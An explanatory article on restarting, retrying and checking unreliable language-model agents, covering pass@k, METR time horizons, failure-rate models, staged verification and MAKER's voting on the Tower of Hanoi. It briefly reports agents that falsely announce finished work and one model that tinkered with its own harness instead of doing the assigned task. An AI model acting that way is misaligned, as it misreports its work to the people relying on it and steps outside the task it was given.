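# Disposable AI agents: restarting and retrying unreliable language-model agents, and the trade-offs

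## What it means to treat agents as disposable

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers and operate other programs. All agents sometimes fail, and one that completes a task may fail at it on another attempt.

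Treating agents as disposable means accepting that any single run may fail, stopping the bad runs, starting new ones, and keeping only the work that passes a check. Another response to unreliability is to build a more dependable agent. Operators of large server fleets have long treated broken machines as disposable, and the people who brought the practice to agents borrowed much of those operators' vocabulary.

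### One attempt at a small task

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its January 2026 guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent has to fix a website's login code, which lets in visitors who leave the password field empty. The model calls a tool to read the authentication files, receives their text, and then calls tools to change some lines and run the tests. After reading the results, it may edit again. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines coding agents by this cycle, in which a model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it.

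The model itself only produces text. The harness is the software that starts the model, gives it tools, records its work and stops it. The context is everything available to the model at a given moment, including its instructions, the files it has read and its own earlier steps. An attempt, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one run at the login bug, from the untouched code to success, failure or termination. The same model can produce better or worse attempts with a different harness, so a success rate always describes the model and harness together.

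A verifier must then decide whether to accept the result. For the login bug, it can be a pair of short test programs, one submitting an empty password and the other no password, which pass if the site refuses both. A verifier can also be a proof checker, a second model or a person, but it should not be the agent's own closing message. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by announcing a flight booking. The announcement is weak evidence, and the verifier should look for a reservation in the airline's database. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, includes a poll on whether someone told by an agent that a change is complete should first inspect the agent's last sentence, the changed code with the test output, the time it took or the number of tools it used. Only the changed code and its test output are evidence of whether the bug is gone.

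Verifiers sometimes accept wrong outputs. For example, a patch that locked every visitor out of the site would pass both password tests. This error is called a false acceptance, and retrying doesn't protect against it because the retries stop once an output passes.

### From servers to agents

Bill Baker first contrasted pets with cattle in a talk on scaling SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, to explain the choice between one ever-larger machine and many ordinary ones. Randy Bias found the presentation in 2011 or 2012, while he was struggling to explain cloud computing to customers. In *The History of Pets vs Cattle* (2016), he says he shifted the emphasis from the number of machines to whether a company could lose one without disruption. In the old way, a company has a mail server called Bob, and when Bob goes down, the chief executive has no email and everyone stops other work to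 deal with it. In the new way, the servers are numbered www001 to www100, and one that fails is "taken out back, shot, and replaced on the line".

Bias defines a pet as a machine that must never be down, so storing data doesn't by itself make a machine a pet. Bias objected when the team behind Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, used "pet" for programs that hold data, because their examples included Cassandra, a database designed to withstand the loss of individual machines. By the same reasoning, an agent can leave files behind for its successors and still be disposable.

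Developers applied the analogy to agents in 2025 and 2026. In the undated note *Pet agents vs. cattle agents*, a developer who signs as Jed admits to using up a quarter of a monthly allowance in three days by running several agents in parallel, restarting them by hand and curating what each one saw. Jed's remedy was a fleet of anonymous workers. Each receives a written task, does it and exits. If a worker fails, another starts the same task from the same inputs, and Jed investigates the task rather than the worker. (Jed credits the metaphor to Baker, though the emphasis on replacement came from Bias.) Steve Yegge, a software engineer and blogger, has also spoken of turning pets into cattle, and built Gas Town, a system for running fleets of coding agents.

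Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a hosted agent service that at first ran everything in one container, a sealed-off software environment. The engineers wrote that they had "adopted a pet": when a container failed, the session was lost, and when one hung, someone had to get it working again. They then moved the harness out of the container and stored the event log separately from both. If a container fails now, the model receives a tool-call error and can request a new container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event.

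The same metaphor covers two practices. Anthropic throws away the machinery but keeps the agent's history, and replacing a container in this way is close to ordinary server management. Jed throws away the history as well, on the view that a run gone wrong is better forgotten. Discarding a run is more radical and raises problems that server operators seldom face.

### Restarting a program and restarting an agent

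Both practices have older roots. Erlang, a programming language from the telephone industry, treats crashing as a normal event. Armstrong (2003), in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, asked how to build dependable systems from programs that contain mistakes. He gave each task to a worker process under a supervisor, which restarts the worker when it fails or, if that does not help, tries something simpler. *Let It Crash Except When You Shouldn't*, by Vinoski, quotes rules from Armstrong's thesis, including "Let it crash" and "Do not program defensively". Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed that Internet services should stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. A dedicated store outside the component holds anything worth keeping, and the off switch is also external, so a component can be stopped even when it is broken. Under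 injected faults, their early prototype completed 78% more client requests than a version without restarts of individual components.

Running the same program again often does not help. Announcing the thesis on a mailing list, Armstrong pointed out that running duplicate copies of a system protects against broken hardware, but two copies of faulty software fail "for exactly the same reason". Restarts work on servers because, as Candea and Fox note, intermittent or transient bugs are a main source of downtime in large systems. A restart clears the bad state, and the unchanged program carries on. If the bug is in the program's logic and the same request arrives, the program crashes again.

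An agent usually behaves differently on a second attempt, even if nothing around it has changed, because the model typically picks each next piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on what came before. One attempt at the login bug may start with the form that collects the password and go wrong there, while the next may open the function that compares passwords and finish in five minutes. A retry can therefore correct a mistake of judgement, whereas restarting an ordinary program would repeat it. The same variation means that one success is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. The attempts are not fully independent, however, because they share a model and a task description, and *Pet agents vs. cattle agents* acknowledges that a retry may take "the same wrong approach".

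Agent failures are also harder to detect. A crashed server stops responding, so a timer can detect the failure, but an agent that chooses the wrong tool, or the right tool at the wrong moment, tends to produce something that looks fine. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* (2026), written by someone building a similar system, describes the problem: "The system doesn't crash. It confidently does the wrong thing." Engineers would classify this as a Byzantine failure, in which a component keeps running and gives false answers. Candea and Fox state that their design does not handle such failures or errors in data, which they leave to other mechanisms, such as running three copies and comparing the results. Restarting agents as if they were servers, without checking their output, therefore deals only with the easier failures.

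Restarting an agent can lose more than restarting a well-designed server, which keeps little in memory that isn't also in a database. An agent an hour into a task has read the code, ruled out dead ends and perhaps taken corrections from a person. Restarting it discards what it learned unless somebody has written that down.

### Four forms of the strategy

The simplest version of the strategy runs attempts in parallel. The operator gives five agents the same instructions and separate copies of the website's code, then keeps a patch that passes the tests. This is quick, but the operator pays for all five attempts even if the first would have been enough.

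Sequential retries save that money but take longer, because the harness starts each new attempt only after the previous one has failed, up to some cap. The wait is trivial for a five-minute bug fix but may not be for a job that takes a day.

A relay suits work too long for one agent. Each agent does a limited amount, saves it and exits, and a fresh agent continues from the files. Bernstein's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record for a program that manages coding agents, describes one version. Each agent receives one to three related tasks and runs for at most 30 minutes by default, and any unfinished work returns to the queue. The designers had studied an earlier project in which twelve agents ran for days. After some hours, agents confused their own work with that of others, and one posted 283 messages, mostly about having nothing to do, and contributed no code. The designers counted three of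 the twelve as reliable producers. This is one team's account of one project, with no comparison run, but it explains why they limited how long an agent runs instead of trying to repair old ones. The Ralph loop, a script that gives the same instructions to one fresh agent after another, is a simple relay.

The last form repeats each small step rather than the whole task. The harness runs the model several times on a single decision, such as which line to change next, and moves on only when enough of the answers agree or one passes a check. An error then wastes only one step of work and is less likely to affect later steps.

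These forms can be combined freely. For example, a relay can retry each of its legs, and any leg can run in parallel. The forms differ in how much work is lost when an agent fails and how much a new attempt carries over from what came before.

The alternative to all four is to raise the success rate of a single run, with a better model, clearer instructions, better tools or a person who steers. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests, had risen from 40% to over 80% in one year. Better models can also make restarts unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to wrap up tasks too early as its context filled, so Anthropic had the harness clear the context at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets became "dead weight". But a newer model can also make an existing system work worse. In a passage that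 Willison (2026) reposted in August, Yegge reports that Gas Town worked very well up to Opus 4.6 but broke down with Opus 4.7, which kept tinkering with Gas Town itself and never got to the real work.

### When one success is enough

Two measures separate the cases in which retries help from those in which only a better agent will do. The first, pass@k (also called coverage), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

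pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With Anthropic's figures of a 75% success rate and three attempts, an agent fails all three with probability 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so pass@3 is 98.4%. It succeeds in all three with probability 0.75³, so pass^3 is 42%. If the same agent makes ten attempts, pass@10 falls short of certainty by about one in a million, while pass^10 is below 6%.

For the login bug, pass@k is the relevant measure because the site needs only one good patch and the failed ones harm nobody. An agent that pays refunds to customers needs every attempt to succeed, because each customer gets only one attempt and a wrong payment leaves the account before the agent can retry. Raising the success rate of a single run from 75% to 90% raises pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, from 42% to 73%. Extra attempts can't do that unless something catches a bad refund before the money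 is sent.

Where such a check exists, retrying can make an agent reliable even if it succeeds on only some attempts. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance per attempt of fixing each of three separate bugs, and the verifier never errs. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixes all three 42% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts per bug raises its chance of fixing each one to 98.4%, and its chance of fixing all three to about 95% (0.984³).

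The formulas can overstate how much retrying helps, because they assume the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. An agent that always solves three of four tasks and never solves the fourth also averages 75%, but its pass@3 is still 75%. If a capable model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task or its tests before the agent, and retrying won't fix a fault in either.

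Even a true pass@k of 98% means only that a good output probably exists among the attempts, and somebody still has to find it. Retrying therefore works only if recognising a good output is easier than producing one reliably. Small software repairs often meet this condition because tests run quickly and cheaply. SWE-bench Verified accepts a patch only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none that passed before. This rule would catch the patch that locks everyone out, provided an existing test logs in with a correct password. Some research questions also meet the condition, such as those in the BrowseComp benchmark, which are hard to answer but easy to check. A market survey does not meet it, because experts may disagree about whether the survey is comprehensive, a model acting as judge needs regular comparison with human judgement, and careful human review is slow and expensive and must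 be repeated for every attempt.

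## How errors accumulate over a long task

How much retries can help depends on how often a single attempt succeeds, and even a careful agent may rarely succeed at a long task. Fixing the login bug takes perhaps a dozen steps, but rebuilding the website's whole account system might take several hundred. An agent that misreads the old database at step 40 can carry out every later step correctly and still lock out half the users.

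The simplest model treats a task as n steps, all of which must go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, the agent gets through two steps with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and the whole task with

P(success) = p^n

This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of attempts. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps 36.6% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts. To succeed nine times out of ten, it can fail no more than about one step in 950 on a 100-step task, or one in 9,500 on a 1,000-step task.

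A step is hard to define, however. A tool call, a one-line edit and the choice of a database design could each count as one, but they carry very different risks.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by counting time instead. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the work as a human would do it. Success then decays with length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and each agent has a half-life h, the length of task that it completes half the time. For a task of length T,

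P(success) = 2^(−T/h)

This is the step formula in another form. If each minute goes right 99% of the time, the chance of getting through T minutes is 0.99^T, which falls to one half at h ≈ 69 minutes. The size of the steps no longer matters, so an hour-long task has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one piece, six ten-minute pieces, or one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces.

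The length of task that an agent can do with reliability r is h × ln(r)/ln(0.5), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is about a third of the half-life for 80% reliability, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens it by a factor of about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time.

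An operator can use this rule to make a rough forecast. If an agent completes 14 out of 20 two-hour tasks, its success rate is 70%, its half-life is about 3.9 hours, and it should complete 49% of four-hour tasks. But with only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 46% to 88%, which puts the half-life anywhere from under two hours to about eleven.

A constant failure rate also means that an agent three hours into a task is just as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first minute. Ord called this "a surprising and interesting property for reasoning agents", since one might expect an agent either to learn as it works or to become confused.

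### METR's time horizon

Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find their lengths, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

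P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

Here h is again the length at which success is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people timed are new to each task, and someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

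Ord's curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and it fitted METR's 2025 results about as well, though he ran no formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate it would be about a third, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

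Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were hard enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It extended the measure in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as far longer than the old ones, and some as more open-ended. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent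 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates, used when no human time is available, fall within a factor of four.

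Horizons measured on one kind of work may also be wrong for another. METR chose self-contained tasks that a program can score, and found that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on research work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He converted them from other benchmarks, so they are not METR's own measurements, but a gap that large is a good reason for an operator to measure success on the work the agent will actually do.

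### Repairs and harmless errors

The formula p^n assumes that any failed step ruins the task, but agents can recover from many errors. An agent that opens the wrong file loses a minute and opens another. One that breaks the login page may see a test fail and fix the page. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting harm, and the agent completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. The formula should therefore count only the errors that the agent doesn't repair, rather than every visible error.

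The half-life model still holds with repairs of this kind, as long as the agent repairs the same share of its errors throughout the task. Success still decays exponentially, but with a half-life ten times as long. If the share changes during the task, the decay is no longer exponential. The share might rise as the agent learns the code and writes more tests, or fall as its context fills up or later work comes to depend on an early mistake.

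Humans seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's 2025 data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. Another possible explanation he gave is that METR pooled people of different ability, and the more able ones kept the average up on long tasks.

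### A failure rate that falls

Gus Hamilton tested the constant rate in January 2026 by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for failure rates that change over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula. Written in terms of the 50% horizon,

P(success) = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate rises during the task if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1.

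Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. He was persuaded because the result was consistent across models. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models fail less often at every stage, but their k has hardly changed.

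With k = 0.6, agents do better than Ord first estimated on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The 80% horizon shrinks from a third of the 50% horizon to less than a sixth, and the 99% horizon from a seventieth to less than a thousandth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could complete tasks of about two minutes at 99% reliability under the Weibull curve, compared with about 35 minutes under a constant failure rate.

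None of these figures for very high reliability deserves much trust. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon from the Weibull is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

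The 80% horizons are uncertain too. METR's fitted curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. This gap is weaker evidence against a constant rate than it looks, because part of it comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which make the curve too shallow. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine even though none of its results had got worse.

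### Easy and hard tasks

METR records whether each attempt passed, and the curves compare short tasks with long ones. They don't show when a run went wrong, so a falling curve doesn't prove that a run becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on any given task, with a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. It then completes 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the one-hour tasks with a single constant rate would predict only 6% for the eight-hour tasks. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so fewer than one in a hundred of the runs that survive eight hours are on hard tasks. The average failure rate among surviving runs therefore falls almost to that of the easy tasks, even though the rate for each run stays constant.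 Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

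The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with task length. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve fitted to human time reflects both this effect and any real change in the agent's failure rate.

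The decision to restart a run depends partly on which explanation is right. If an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, a run that has lasted for hours is worth protecting, because a restart returns the agent to the period when failure is most likely. If the falling curve comes from mixed task difficulty, the long run mainly indicates that the task is easy. A new attempt would face the same low failure rate, and restarting would lose only the work already done. Telling these explanations apart would require running an agent many times on the same task and recording when each run first went irreparably wrong.

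### What this means for restarting a whole task

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability P, and a perfect verifier stops the retries at the first success, the expected number of attempts is 1/P. When P is 25%, the expected number is four, but the first four attempts all fail 32% of the time.

If the failure rate is constant, the expected number of attempts, 1/P, equals 2^(T/h), which grows exponentially with task length. The Weibull curve gives 2^((T/h)^k), which grows more slowly when k is below 1. METR's curve gives 1 + (T/h)^β, which grows even more slowly on very long tasks. The table compares the three curves using k = 0.6 and a β slope of 1, which roughly matches the 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each cell gives the success rate of one attempt and the expected number of attempts.

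| Task length, in 50% horizons | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93%; 1.1 | 84%; 1.2 | 91%; 1.1 |
| 1 | 50%; 2 | 50%; 2 | 50%; 2 |
| 2 | 25%; 4 | 35%; 2.9 | 33%; 3 |
| 4 | 6%; 16 | 20%; 4.9 | 20%; 5 |
| 8 | 0.4%; 256 | 9%; 11 | 11%; 9 |
| 16 | 0.002%; 65,536 | 3%; 39 | 6%; 17 |

Up to about twice the horizon, the choice of curve hardly matters, and restarting the whole task is reasonable if attempts are cheap. At eight times the horizon, the task may take around ten attempts under the Weibull curve or 256 under the constant rate. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator of agent costs, lets users switch between the two. With its default settings of a five-hour horizon and k = 0.7, a forty-hour task needs about 20 attempts under the Weibull curve, nearly twice the table's figure, so even a small error in k makes a large difference. Each attempt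 at a longer task is also more expensive, especially if nobody discovers a failure until the end. Dividing the work into stages and checking each one can avoid much of this growth in attempts and cost.

These calculations, like the pass@k formula, assume that every task is equally hard. Among the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, restarts would mostly have helped with the third where its results were mixed. Without a cap on attempts, an operator could have kept paying for retries on the hopeless third indefinitely.

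## Splitting a task into short stages that are checked

Restarting a whole task throws away the steps that went right. If the harness checks the work at intervals and saves whatever passes, an agent has to redo only the steps since the last save when something fails. For example, an agent rebuilding the website's account system could move the old database first, and the harness could test the result before any agent starts on the login page.

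### The best length for a stage

Checks take work too, so the shortest stages don't always minimize the total work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out this trade-off for a task of n steps. Each step takes one model call and goes wrong with probability e. After every k steps, the harness runs a check that takes as much work as c calls and never errs. If the stage fails, the harness discards it and restarts from the last saved state.

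An attempt at a stage succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so a stage takes (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. Each attempt costs k calls for the work and c for the check, and there are n/k stages. The expected total is therefore

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − e)^(−k)

The table applies this to a task of 1,000 steps, with a 1% error rate and checks that cost five calls each.

| Steps per stage | Attempts per stage | Total cost, in calls |
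|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 6,061 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 2,103 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1,528 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1,818 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 2,869 |
| 200 | 7.46 | 7,650 |
| 1,000 | 23,164 | 23.3 million |

The job takes the fewest calls when each stage is about 20 steps long. The agent then makes about 61 attempts to get through 50 stages, using about 1,530 calls, of which some 300 are for checks. If the harness checks only the finished task, the same job takes about 23 million calls. Checking every step takes four times as many calls as checking every 20 steps, because most of the calls are spent checking steps that were right.

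The exact optimum is k = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c)/2, where β = −ln(1 − e). When errors are rare, this is close to √(c/e), so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. If the rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the best stage length only rises from 20 steps to 68. When the optimum is 20 steps, any length from 10 to 40 keeps the expected work within about 10% of the minimum.

The formula also gives bounds when the error rate varies. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the rate always stays between two values, whatever happened earlier in the run, the expected number of calls stays between the formula's results for those values. With 20-step stages and a rate that varies between 0.5% and 2%, the job would take between about 1,380 and 1,870 calls on average.

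The effort each check takes matters more. The formula assumes that this effort is the same however long the stage is. That is roughly true of running the website's test suite, but a person takes about twice as long to read twice as much changed code. If the effort of a check grows in proportion to the length of the stage, single-step stages take the least total effort.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. Each step multiplied a number, added another and kept the last 16 digits, and the model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. When a check counted as 1, 4 or 16 calls, the st-age lengths that used the fewest calls overall were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. The researchers then fixed a rule for choosing the stage length and applied it to 100 new chains. The rule led to four-step stages, which used 25.2 calls per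 chain, exactly as forecast, and one chain failed. Checking was easy because an ordinary program could work out the right answer to each stage. Few real tasks come with such a program, and there is little need for an agent on those that do.

### When the check makes mistakes

A real verifier sometimes accepts bad work and sometimes rejects good work. Let w be the probability that an attempt at a stage is wrong, f the probability that a check accepts a wrong result, and r the probability that it rejects a right one. If the harness runs t checks and requires all of them to pass, the probability that an accepted stage is wrong is

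q = w·f^t / (w·f^t + (1 − w)(1 − r)^t)

and the probability that at least one of m accepted stages is wrong is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

In the example above, 18% of attempts at a 20-step stage go wrong. Suppose a check accepts a fraction f = 10% of the bad attempts and rejects a fraction r = 5% of the good ones. With one check per stage, the finished task is wrong 69% of the time, even though every stage has passed. A second check reduces this to 12% and a third to 1.3%, while the total number of calls rises from about 1,570 to 2,030 and then 2,490. Each extra check multiplies the odds of an accepted error by f/(1 − r), which is about a tenth here.

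This works only if the checks' errors are independent. Running the same test suite three times gives the same result each time, so the second and third checks would have to test for different faults.

### One agent for every step

Many stages have no test. For these, the harness can run the stage several times and accept an answer that keeps coming up. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER, the best-known system of this kind, which the company's AI lab built with UT Austin. MAKER gives each step to a separate agent, takes votes on every step, and discards replies that look confused. Each agent is a single model call with no tools and no memory of earlier steps.

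The developers tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes 2^n − 1 moves. In earlier tests at Apple, the accuracy of leading reasoning models had collapsed beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

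Each agent receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for finding the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next agent.

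For every step, the harness collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. To see how reliable this is, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all the wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer ends k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. It follows that

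P(one step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

P(all s steps are right) = [1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)]^s

If each reply is 99% accurate and the winning move must lead by k = 3 votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole 20-disk puzzle without an error. With k = 4, a wrong move wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 98.9%. The average number of votes per step is close to k/(2p − 1), where p is the accuracy per reply, so the larger lead raises the total by about a third, from about 3.2 million calls to 4.3 million.

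Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate per step by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this example. The same reliability on a task 99 times as long therefore needs only one more vote. For a target probability t of completing all s steps, the required lead is about

k = ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps itself. With restarts of the whole task and a constant error rate, the cost would grow exponentially.

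Giving each agent several steps would make the voting less efficient. Two agents' answers would count as the same only if all their steps matched, and every vote would repeat the whole stage. Checking would then cost more for longer stages, and Zhao and colleagues also find single steps cheapest under that condition. Neither calculation includes the cost of resending the rules with each call, which favours somewhat longer stages.

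### Models, errors and discarded replies

Before the full run, MAKER's developers estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. The rate hardly changed as they added disks, and some small models without extended reasoning did about as well as reasoning models. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token (a fragment of a word, the unit companies charge by). But gpt-4.1-mini would complete the full task for thousands of dollars less than any other model in that group. The openly available gpt-oss-20B looked cheaper still, but the developers used gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable over millions of calls.

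On replies of ordinary length, gpt-4.1-mini made about one error per thousand moves. The developers wanted a 95% chance of a perfect solution, and k = 3 was enough. At exactly one error per thousand moves, the formula gives a 99.9% chance. The developers also ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times, which suggested that errors were close to independent.

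MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than about 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. The length limit is there because a confused model tends to ramble. The error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once replies passed roughly 700 tokens. In one sample reply, the model counted a disk as free to move although a smaller one lay on top of it, found more legal moves than the procedure allowed, and contradicted itself repeatedly until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

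Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely improved the average error rate. They were more harmful because they clustered on particular steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the harness allowed long replies and repaired faulty formatting, and discarding such replies reduced it. A few odd steps remained, such as step 10,241, which took 18 votes to reach the right answer because several replies read the list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

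### Steps that voting cannot fix

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The developers supplied the procedure and knew the number of steps in advance. The positions of the disks contain all the information the next agent needs, and a program can check whether two answers are the same. Cognizant describes MAKER as executing a known plan, and names planning and generating ideas as the next step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) point out that models which fail at the puzzle move by move can still write a short Python program that solves it. Running such a program would be the practical way to solve the puzzle, so the million-step run is useful as evidence about reliable execution.

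Pushkin and Abbé also tried lead-by-3 voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a row of n red checkers and a row of n blue ones must change places by sliding and jumping along a line. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 255 when n is 15. The researchers again supplied a winning strategy. With one GPT-5.2 call per vote, the system succeeded in 100% of runs at n = 14, none at n = 15, 96% at n = 16 and none at n = 17.

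The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. In those cases it usually chose a good move and then miscopied the board, adding or losing a checker in a long row of one colour. Voting makes such a step worse. If each reply is right only 40% of the time and the wrong replies agree, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a vote requires a lead of 3, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of 10. A later agent can't repair the error because it sees only the faulty board. One such step is enough to ruin the whole task, so an operator needs to know the accuracy of the worst step as well as the average before relying on votes.

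Even milder shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the example of a ledger entry that a model gets wrong 5.5% of the time. If an occasional shared failure causes a modest correlation of 0.12 between replies, an unlimited number of votes still leaves an error rate of 0.7%.

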